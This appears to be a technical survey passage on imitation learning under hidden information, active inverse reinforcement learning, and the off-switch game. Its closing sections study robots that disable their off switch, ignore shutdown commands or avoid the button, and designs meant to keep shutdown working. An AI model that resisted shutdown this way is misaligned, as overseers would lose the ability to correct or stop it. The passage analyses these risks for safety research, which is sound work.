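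Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* that imitation produces this kind of averaging in general. If many situations look the same to the learner, the best imitator takes each action with the expert's average probability across those situations. They use "imitation gap" to mean the difference between the expert's policy and the imitator's, rather than the loss in return that it causes.

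If listening were always accurate, a single report would be enough. The learner would receive the penalty for listening after one step and the treasure after two, for a return of γ(10γ − 1). Vuorio and colleagues give 10γ − 1, which omits a factor of γ. At γ = 0.99, the two formulas give about 8.8 and 8.9, both far above −45.

### How long to listen

Each report is 85 per cent accurate, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the door it names by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Two conflicting reports cancel out, so only the difference between the number of reports for each door matters. The table is for an undiscounted episode that ends when the agent opens a door.

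| Open a door when one side leads by | Chance of treasure | Average return from opening | Average number of reports | Best rule if each report costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess) | 50% | −45 | 0 | more than 38.5 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | 7.8 to 38.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 7.8 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 9.4 | 4.2 | 0.34 to 1.8 |

With the true penalty of 1 per report, the agent should wait for a lead of three, which gives a return of 9.4 − 4.2 = 5.2, compared with 4.0 for a lead of two. Kaelbling et al. found that a lead of two was optimal, but in their version a new round begins each time the agent opens a door, so extra listening also delays the next treasure. When they reduced the accuracy to 65 per cent, the agent had to wait for a lead of five.

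To follow these rules, the learner's policy has to depend on the history of the episode. The states T₁ and T₂ show only the latest report, so a policy based only on the current state can't do better than 85 per cent accuracy.

### A reward for actions the expert never took

Vuorio and colleagues estimate the reward weights using inference over each expert's context, then change the reward in two ways before planning. First, they rescale it to lie between r_min and r_max, because the demonstrations do not determine its scale. In the tiger problem, they set these limits to −100 and 10, the true values of the tiger and the treasure.

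They then replace the reward for a list of exploratory states and actions that the designer has supplied. In the tiger problem the list contains T₁ and T₂. The new reward is

r = k × r_max

where k lies between r_min/r_max and 1. A value of −10 would make listening as bad as meeting the tiger, and −0.1 gives the true reward of −1. The designer expresses uncertainty about k as a distribution p(k), called the cost-of-exploration prior.

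Vuorio and colleagues argue that the problem has no solution without prior information of this sort. An expert who knows where the tiger is has no reason to listen, whether the penalty for listening is 1 or 50. The demonstrations therefore show that listening is not rewarding in itself, but they put no upper limit on the penalty. Inverse reinforcement learning can fit the same behaviour by penalising the listening states heavily, and a learner with that reward would guess where the tiger is rather than listen.

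### Planning with a changing belief

The last stage is to solve a Bayes-adaptive decision process, in which the learner plans for what it may find out as well as for what it may earn. After a history h of states and actions, its belief about the context is

p(θ|h) ∝ p(θ) Π P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ,θ)

The product runs over the steps so far. The posterior for an expert's context also included the probability of each action, because experts see θ when they choose their actions. The learner chose its own actions without seeing θ, so only the consequences of those actions provide evidence about θ.

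The learner looks for the policy over histories that maximises

J = E[Σ γᵗ r̄(sₜ,aₜ)]

where the expectation covers the possible contexts and what may happen in each. The reward r̄ is r_max times the mean of k for exploratory states and actions, and w̄·φ for all others, where w̄ holds the rescaled weights. A policy that maximises J is called Bayes-optimal. It values a report by how much the report improves later decisions. For example, one report raises the average return from opening a door from −45 to −6.5, so a single report is worth buying at any price below 38.5.

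J depends only on the mean of the reward, as in Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, so the spread of the posterior over w and the spread of p(k) don't affect the policy. For example, a uniform prior on k from −0.2 to 0 leads to the same policy as a fixed k of −0.1.

The learner therefore explores only because it is uncertain about θ. With k = −0.1, it would listen if it didn't know where the tiger was, even if it knew every reward exactly. If it knew the tiger's position, it would open the other door immediately, however unsure it was about the size of the rewards.

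Vuorio and colleagues say that k sets how risk-averse the learner is. This kind of caution differs from optimising CVaR because the learner still maximises an average. A higher k lowers the penalty for listening, so the learner listens more and meets the tiger less often.

### What happens as k changes

Vuorio and colleagues tested the method on the tiger problem, using uniform priors with different means and ten random seeds for each prior. They trained the policies with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values, and supplied the exact belief about θ.

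As the mean of k rose towards 1, the learner listened for longer and found the treasure more often, but at k = 1 it could listen forever without opening a door. Without the exploration prior, the reward from IRL did not lead to the desired listening.

The success rate doesn't account for time spent listening, so a learner can reach nearly 100 per cent by listening for too long. If it collects 20 reports before opening the right door, its return is −10. The results show that k controls the amount of listening, as the theory predicts, but a high success rate doesn't mean that k is well chosen.

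The upper end of the range is also hard to reconcile with the rewards as written. If the treasure gives a reward of 10 once and nothing follows, a learner that received 10k per report at γ = 0.99 would prefer to listen forever at any k above 0.01, but Vuorio and colleagues describe this behaviour only at k = 1.

A possible explanation is that the inferred reward also gave a high value to the final state, where the agent stays after opening a door. IRL may have inferred this because experts who never listen get there sooner. If that state were worth r_max at every step, each report would earn 10(1 − k) less than a step in the final state. The value of k that matches the true penalty of 1 would then be 0.9 instead of −0.1. A designer who knows the true penalty for listening therefore can't choose k without examining the inferred reward.

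### The maze

A second experiment puts the two doors in a grid. The learner can move in four directions or listen in any cell. After it enters a door and finds the tiger or the gold, it returns to a nearby cell and starts another round with the same θ. The expert always takes the shortest path to the gold and never listens.

Vuorio and colleagues compared three rewards over eight seeds: a hand-written reward, the reward inferred by IRL, and the inferred reward with the exploration prior added. The learner chose its first door at random when trained on the inferred reward alone, but adding the prior made its policy similar to the one trained on the hand-written reward. Several intermediate values of k worked about equally well, while values outside that range made the learner listen too much or too little.

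The rewards in the maze ran from −0.05 to 1 and the listed k was 0.01, so the learner earned a small positive reward for each report. This doesn't make it listen forever, because the gold is available again in every round. If a round took 20 steps and the other cells were worth nothing, collecting gold would earn an average of 0.05 per step, five times as much as listening.

It is unclear how hard this test was, because the main text and the appendix describe it differently. The observations are images of the grid in the main text, but in the appendix they are one-hot coordinates, vectors in which a single 1 marks the agent's position. The reward features are a full table with one entry per state. If the appendix is right, the experiment doesn't show that the method can work from pixels. Listening is also stochastic in the main text, but in the appendix it shows the true θ. If it does show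 the true θ, one report is enough, and the learner never has to weigh conflicting evidence as it does in the tiger problem.

### How much the designer supplies

In both experiments, the learner gathered information about the hidden context when it had the exploration prior and guessed when it didn't. The demonstrations showed which outcome the experts wanted and, in the maze, how they reached it. The designer supplied the list of exploratory states, the value of k, and the limits r_min and r_max.

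Those limits matter as much as k. If the penalty for meeting the tiger were 1 instead of 100, the best rule would be to listen once and open the door, rather than wait for a lead of three. Nearly perfect experts would behave the same way in both cases, so their demonstrations can't show which rule is right. In the published test, the limits matched the true rewards, which a designer would not normally know.

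Vuorio and colleagues correctly point out that their method finds the Bayes-optimal policy for any exploration prior, even an uninformative one, but this doesn't protect a designer who gets the prior wrong. Only the mean of k affects the policy, so a wider distribution with the same mean, chosen to reflect doubt about listening costs, gives the same policy. The learner also receives no rewards at test time that it could use to correct the mistake.

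The list of exploratory states may be harder to supply than k. In the tiger problem, the list follows from how the problem is built. For larger problems, Vuorio and colleagues suggest collecting safe behaviour from non-expert people or programs and treating the states they visit as open to exploration, but they have not tested this. Vuorio describes the results in the thesis, including these, as limited to relatively small problems.

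### When copying the expert is enough

For some hidden contexts, the learner needs only behaviour that the expert also shows. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies problems where the learner can discover θ by acting, and where early mistakes do little lasting harm. In its main example, one of five levers is correct for the whole episode, and each pull gives a plus or minus sign that is sometimes wrong. The expert knows the correct lever and nearly always pulls it. The learner sees the signs but no rewards, and can find the correct lever by trying the different levers.

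A learner can still fail here if it treats its own actions as the expert's. Suppose experts pull the wrong lever 10 per cent of the time, the signs are wrong 30 per cent of the time, and the learner pulls one of five levers at random and gets a minus. The correct calculation uses only the sign, and the probability that the lever is the right one is 0.3/(0.3 + 4 × 0.7), or 10 per cent. A cloned policy treats the pull as an expert's, so it also multiplies in the probability of the action, which is 0.9 if that lever is correct and 0.025 if another one is. This gives 79 per cent.

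The cloned policy pulls the same lever again, treats its own choice as further evidence that the lever is right, and may never switch. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In one setting, the policy was still right only a fifth of the time after 2,000 steps, no better than chance. Engineers have seen similar behaviour in self-driving cars that keep braking or steering because they were already doing so.

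Training on the learner's own behaviour avoids the error. In DAgger, for example, the learner acts and the expert shows what it would have done in the states the learner reaches. Other methods, including maximum entropy IRL, compare the learner's behaviour in the environment with the demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues prove that the long-run average loss of a DAgger-like method is at most εH, where ε is its eventual error in matching the expert and H bounds the loss from recovering from a mistake. For behavioural cloning, the bound sums the errors over the whole episode, including early errors made before the learner can know θ.

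They also tested this on simulated robots that had to run at a hidden target speed, training each method four times. The expert saw the target, but in one task the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving behavioural cloning a memory of the last five steps made it perform worse, but DAgger's performance did not decline sharply.

These methods can't solve the tiger problem. If the learner asks the expert at the start what to do, the expert names a door, and across episodes the two answers average out to a random choice. Neither answer leads the learner to listen for the tiger. Opening the wrong door also ends the episode, so the learner can't make up the loss later.

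### Training with the true reward

A learner that can observe the true reward during training can discover listening by trial and error. Weihs and colleagues use the expert's help as well. Their method, ADVISOR, minimises

w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reinforcement learning loss

where w(s) is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the reward weights. To set it, they train a second policy purely to imitate the expert from what the learner can see. If that policy reproduces the expert's action in a situation, w(s) is near 1 and the learner imitates. If it can't, w(s) is near 0 and the learner relies on the reward.

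In the tiger problem, the second policy would at first give the expert's door a probability of one half, so the learner would have to learn from rewards whether to listen. Once the learner had heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other, it could predict the expert's choice with 99.5 per cent confidence and safely copy it.

Weihs and colleagues explain why imitating first and learning from rewards later can be harmful. Suppose there are four doors, and the first opens with a long code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and the others give −2 each, and only the expert knows which one is good. A learner that imitates the expert picks one of those three at random, for an average reward of −2/3. Entering the code would be better, but the learner has been trained not to try, and reinforcement learning would have to find the whole code by chance. Across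 13 tasks, including navigation in realistic indoor scenes, their method, ADVISOR, did better than imitation, reinforcement learning, and fixed combinations of the two.

*Look Before You LEAP* (2026) takes a similar approach with image models. A teacher model answers questions about an image after seeing a close-up of the relevant part, while the student sees only the whole image and has to choose where to zoom in. Copying the teacher can improve the student's answers, but the student can't learn how to obtain the close-up this way, so the method adds rewards that a program can verify.

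ADVISOR would need the penalties for the tiger (100) and for a report (1) during training. If those numbers are available, there is little reason to infer a reward from demonstrations. Vuorio and colleagues address the case where they are unavailable by replacing the missing information with a prior.

### Changing what the expert knows

Another option is to adapt the expert to the learner. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) trains a teacher that has extra information but restricts it to behaviour that a student without that information can imitate. *RAIL* (2026) also makes the teacher's policy compatible with what the student can observe. These methods suit simulated teachers, which the designer can retrain, but not a fixed set of human demonstrations.

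Such changes are not always worthwhile, because an ordinary expert with extra information can still be a good teacher. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that, on simulated walking and object-handling tasks, copying such an expert was faster than reinforcement learning without the extra information. The advantage seemed larger on tasks where reinforcement learning was slow. The paper proposes smoothing the expert's policy before the student copies it, which takes less computation than retraining the expert repeatedly.

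The designer can hide the information from human experts. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), people inserted pegs without seeing the hole's shape, or played a maze game with part of the view concealed. They explored more, and policies cloned from them did better on new tasks than policies cloned from fully informed experts. *Racing the Clock* (2026) applies the idea to a planning program that teaches a robot to search for objects, comparing a planner that knows where the object is with one that must search room by room.

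Hiding information from the expert could also replace the hand-set prior on k. In the tiger problem, an expert who doesn't know θ has to listen, and the learner can infer the penalty for listening from how much the expert listens. If the expert always waits for a lead of three, and the learner knows the values of the tiger and the treasure, the penalty per report must be between 0.34 and 1.8. The inference would be harder, because the learner would need a model of an expert who acts on beliefs instead of known states. The designer would also have to decide how much to hide. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* notes that hiding too little produces no exploration, while hiding too much can make the expert wander almost at random.

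## When should the learner ask for more information?

If the robot at the lawn could find out whether the owner minds before it chose a route, its expected return would rise from 8 to 9.6. The increase of 1.6 is the value of the information, so the robot should ask whenever asking reduces its return by less than that. This is also the expected regret of the shortcut, which returns 16 less than the safe route in one case out of ten.

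Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967, which states that free information never lowers a learner's expected return:

Σ P(E) max E[V^π | E] ≥ max E[V^π]

The sum runs over the possible answers E, and each maximum is over policies π. After any answer, the learner could still follow the policy it would have chosen without asking, so asking can't lower its expected reward. Ramachandran and Amir's theorem still holds after each answer, since the learner then plans for the new posterior mean. An answer is valuable only if it moves that mean far enough to change the best policy.

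A demonstration is noisier than a direct answer. Suppose the owner follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.2 and makes the trip once while the robot watches. An owner who doesn't mind the tracks takes the shortcut with probability 0.65, and one who minds takes it with probability 0.04. If the owner takes the shortcut, the robot's probability that the owner minds falls from 0.1 to 0.007. If the owner takes the safe route, it rises to 0.23. The safe route is better when this probability is above 0.16, so the robot will copy whichever route it sees. The robot's expected return is then 8.58, which makes the demonstration worth 0.58, about a third as much as a direct answer.

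Suppose the robot had started with a probability of 0.05. Seeing the owner take the safe route would raise it only to 0.12, and the robot would cross the lawn whatever the owner did. The robot would still learn something about the reward, but the demonstration would have no value because it could not change the robot's choice. Two demonstrations could have value, because seeing two safe trips would raise the probability to 0.28. A learner that estimates the value of each query separately can therefore stop asking too soon.

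### Rules for choosing a query

In active IRL, the learner chooses a state and the expert demonstrates what to do from there. Calculating the value of every possible query would require replanning for every possible answer, so most methods use a simpler score.

One score is the expected information gain about the reward, the average amount by which a demonstration τ from state s would reduce the entropy of the posterior:

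gain(s) = E[log P(τ|s,r) − log P(τ|s)]

The average is over rewards r drawn from the posterior and over the demonstrations that an expert with each reward would give. On the lawn, the robot starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and one demonstration removes 0.11 bits on average.

This score is suited to learning the reward itself, but it may waste queries when the learner only needs to act well. At the fork, for example, learning the sum w₁ + w₂ would greatly narrow the posterior without changing the choice of road.

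*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a related problem with two states. In the first, action a₁ gives a reward of 5 or 7 with equal probability, and a₂ gives 1. In the second, each action independently gives 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. Knowing the exact rewards would not raise the expected reward in the first state, where a₁ is always better, but would raise it by 0.09 in the second. An early rule by Lopes and colleagues nevertheless chooses to query the first state, because it measures uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities. That query would also reveal little about the reward, because with the example's β = 2 the expert takes a₁ more than 99.9 per cent of the time whether it gives 5 or 7.

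*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown, Cui and Niekum, scores each state by the risk of regret. The learner applies the earlier percentile bound on lost return to its current best policy, starting from each state. It asks about the state with the highest 95th percentile and stops asking when no state's percentile exceeds a chosen limit. The limit can be a fraction of the optimal return, such as 5 per cent, which is easier to choose than a number of reward units.

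Like any VaR, the percentile ignores sufficiently rare losses. On the lawn, the shortcut's 95th percentile of regret is 16, so the robot asks. If the probability that the owner minds the shortcut were 0.04, the percentile would be zero and the robot would stop asking, even though a reliable answer would still reduce expected regret by 0.64.

In a grid with a barrier, Brown, Cui and Niekum found that choosing queries at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as their rule, ActiveVaR, to bring the worst-case loss close to zero. They also tested queries in which the robot shows its own behaviour and a person marks the good and bad parts. With these queries, the robot learned more from each one when it used a rule based on information gain, but that rule took 866 seconds to choose a query, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. In simulated table-setting tasks, the robot generated 50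 possible arrangements of the objects and asked where a vase or spoon should go in the riskiest one. It made smaller placement errors than a robot that asked about random arrangements.

ActiveVaR may query the wrong state because regret at a state can come from a later decision. Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which both actions in state s₀ lead to s₁. One action in s₀ is worth 2 and the other −2, one in s₁ is worth 10 and the other −10, and the learner doesn't know which action is better in either state. With γ = 0.9, the regret from s₀ is riskier because it includes the possible mistake in s₁, so ActiveVaR queries s₀. If episodes start in either state equally often, learning the right action in s₀ lowers expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas learning the right action in s₁ would lower it to 1.

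### A guarantee for noisy experts

Bajgar and colleagues propose a rule with a proven limit on the number of queries. The goal is a policy that is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that its return is within ε of the best possible with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Their rule, PAC-EIG, looks at the immediate regret of the learner's action π(s) in each state:

V*(s) − Q*(s,π(s))

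This is the loss from taking that one action and then behaving optimally, so it excludes later mistakes. The rule compares the learner's action with each alternative and sorts the result into three classes: no loss, a loss below ε(1 − γ), or a larger loss. It then picks the query that should provide the most information about these classes, so differences in reward that don't affect them don't influence the choice.

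The proof has three steps. If no policy meets the PAC condition, then in at least one state the learner's action has a substantial probability of a large loss. While learning, the learner picks the action most likely to be optimal, so that action also has a substantial probability of being right. A Boltzmann expert would behave differently in these two cases, so watching the expert in that state must provide some minimum amount of information. The initial uncertainty about the classes is finite, so the learner must eventually meet the condition. With S states and A actions, the expected number of queries is at most

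4 ln 3 × A³(A − 1)⁴S² / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

At the fork, with β = 0.2, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about eight million. Yet under a standard normal prior, three choices of a₁ are enough to meet the condition, because they leave only a 3 per cent probability that a₂ is better. The theorem proves that the method can't get stuck, but it doesn't help in planning how many demonstrations to collect.

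The theorem also assumes a finite problem, known transition probabilities and an expert who follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β. The probability 1 − δ comes from the learner's own posterior, so a wrong model of the expert could make the policy fail more often. Earlier guarantees for active IRL required the stronger assumption that the expert never errs.

Bajgar and colleagues ran each of their gridworld tests with 16 random seeds. One grid contained a jail that the agent could not leave. Under an earlier rule by Kweon and colleagues, the learner asks for demonstrations that pass through states where the expert's action is hard to predict. All actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert acts randomly there, and the learner asked about the jail every time and learned nothing useful. At the fork, it would similarly keep asking about s₁. With either of the new rules, PAC-EIG or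 information gain about the reward, the learner found an optimal policy within ten queries in all 16 runs.

On a 10 × 10 grid with only two starting states, the best rule was a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the learner expects to visit it. It reached zero regret by the 50th query. Plain PAC-EIG, the version covered by the theorem, did about as well as information gain and ActiveVaR, so the improvement came from the weighting. On an 8 × 8 grid where episodes could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new rules despite having no guarantee.

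### Asking with an approximate posterior

Query rules need a posterior that responds to new data. Bajgar and colleagues tested this on random gridworlds when they introduced QVIRL in 2026. Each method used information gain about the reward to choose up to 30 starting states for five-step demonstrations. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, which was again the reference. AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after ten queries, probably because its variances don't shrink properly as evidence accumulates.

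In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states, QVIRL started from one expert trajectory, then chose among 100 candidate states and received ten steps of demonstration from each state it picked. Over ten runs, choosing states by information gain or ActiveVaR worked substantially better than choosing them at random. All the candidates came from expert data, so the test doesn't show whether the method would choose sensible queries in situations that experts avoid.

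### Using successor features to choose labels

A learner may have plenty of recorded behaviour but few reward labels. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* studies which steps to label. The learner fits w to the labels it has, and its uncertainty about the reward of a step is

σ²(s,a) = φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, where Λ = λI + Σφφᵀ

The sum runs over the labelled steps, and λ is again the strength of the prior. The researchers prove a bound on the learner's loss with two parts. The first depends only on the recorded transitions, so labels can't change it. The second depends on the average of σ² over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. Uncertainty elsewhere doesn't affect the bound, as with the worthless queries above.

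The learner doesn't know the optimal policy, so the paper's method, SURE, uses successor features as a substitute. It takes the steps with the highest estimated Q-values as targets. For each unlabelled step, it calculates the dot product of ψ(s,a) with the features of each target, which is large if the current policy tends to go from that step towards similar ones. It averages these products and mixes the result with the frequency of steps in the data, to get a weight ρ(s,a). The step to label is the one with the highest value of

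ρ(s,a) × σ²/(1 + σ²).

After each label, the learner updates its reward, policy and scores. The table shows the percentage of states that had to be labelled before the learner reached 95 per cent of the return it gets when every state is labelled. The information-directed method looks for labels that would best distinguish between promising policies.

| | SURE | Information-directed | ρ alone | Uncertainty alone | Random |
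|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.46% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 0.64% | 2.51% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running | 0.71% | 6.18% | 4.10% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

Neither half of the score works well alone. The percentages are small partly because the datasets are large, and 0.2 per cent of the medium maze dataset is still roughly 4,000 labels. The labels are also true rewards, whereas a demonstration gives only indirect evidence about rewards. A Bayesian IRL learner could use the same weighting to choose demonstrations, but these experiments don't test that.

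### The off-switch game

A person who stops a machine also gives it information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a robot considers an action worth U to a person. The person knows U but the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a return of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

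Suppose the lawn robot proposes the shortcut and the owner always decides correctly. The owner allows the trip with probability 0.9, so waiting returns 9 on average, compared with 8 for crossing at once. The gain is 1 instead of 1.6 because the robot can't take the safe route after a refusal. In general, the gain from waiting is the smaller of two quantities:

E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)

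The first is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting at once. Both are positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so it prefers to leave the switch working. The argument depends on the person's choice being connected to U, because the robot would gain nothing from a switch tripped at random, for example by lightning.

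People also make mistakes. An owner who follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.2 makes the wrong decision 12 per cent of the time, and waiting then has an expected return of only 7.8. The robot does better by crossing without permission. Even after a refusal, the probability that the owner minds would be only 0.45, so crossing would still have a positive expected return. In this example, waiting is better only if the owner is more likely to mind than to make a mistake.

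Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes refuse to defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any belief about U and any pattern of human error. The robot needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the person judges correctly in each case. (Their printed condition for acting without permission contains a slip that would make it impossible to meet, but the expected values in their proof give the right one.)

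### When the incentive disappears

The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the owner never errs, the gain is 10 times the probability that the owner minds, so it falls from 1 to 0.01 as that probability drops from 0.1 to 0.001. The loss from any appreciable delay would then exceed the gain from waiting. A completely certain robot has no reason to wait, and if the owner might err, it has a reason to disable the switch.

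Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty can't provide lasting control, because instead of deferring, an uncertain machine may do better to learn what it needs by observing people and then act without them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. In their game, the person is the robot's only source of information about U, but a robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

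A narrow posterior can be inaccurate, so it doesn't show that a machine has really learned what people want and no longer needs an off switch. In the earlier example, the expert liked the view from s₁, but the learner became nearly certain that the expert valued quiet. If the expert then objected to a quiet road with no view, the learner would probably treat the objection as a mistake.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming error makes a robot ignore a shutdown instruction. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52x, where x is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows it. One robot in ten has a sign error and values the risky option at 2 + 52x. The faulty robot therefore values that option at 2 or 54 and shutting down at 0, so it ignores the instruction whatever it believes about x. The person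 loses 50 when the robot is faulty and x is 1, which happens in 5 per cent of games, and these losses outweigh anything the person can gain in the others. The robot's uncertainty about x doesn't prevent this because the error is in the formula, which the robot treats as certain.

The incentive to ask can also disappear without a programming error. Neth considers an assistant that might book a hotel whose value to the client is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mishears more than 1.2 per cent of answers, asking is worse. Good's theorem also requires an agent that maximises expected return and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. A risk-averse agent may refuse free information, and exact updating is often too hard to compute.

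The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption and finds that a robot should sometimes avoid being switched off, even when it is helping a perfectly rational person, because the person may lack facts that the robot has.

### Ways to keep the switch working

A designer could try to keep the robot uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is only partly rational, the robot must be uncertain for it to leave its off switch enabled, and warns against models that ignore uncertainty. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true posterior. Adding more uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to choose a good action to propose, and the loss grew with the number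 of actions available.

The robot could also check its model of the person. Carey describes a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the robot obeys for a trial period and compares the instructions with its predictions. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. This would catch many errors, but Carey points out that a robot unable to tell two actions apart could predict every instruction correctly and still always carry out the worse one.

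Carey prefers a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that shuts the robot down on command whatever the rest of the program calculates. In the game with the sign error, this raises the person's expected return to 0.9. The module fails if the robot can avoid situations where the person can use the button. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a correctly programmed robot may then shut itself down for the reward. Making the robot indifferent to shutdown once it reaches the button isn't enough either, since even a tiny benefit from another route would give it a reason to avoid the button.

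*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes deference a goal in its own right instead of deriving it from uncertainty about the reward. The agent has five separate objectives, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its side effects, and doing its task. No gain on the task can therefore justify disobeying a shutdown command. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in a single round of the partially observable game. The agent would still have a reason to defer when its posterior over the task reward is narrow, but the designer would have to specify the higher objectives correctly rather than rely on the agent to infer them from behaviour.
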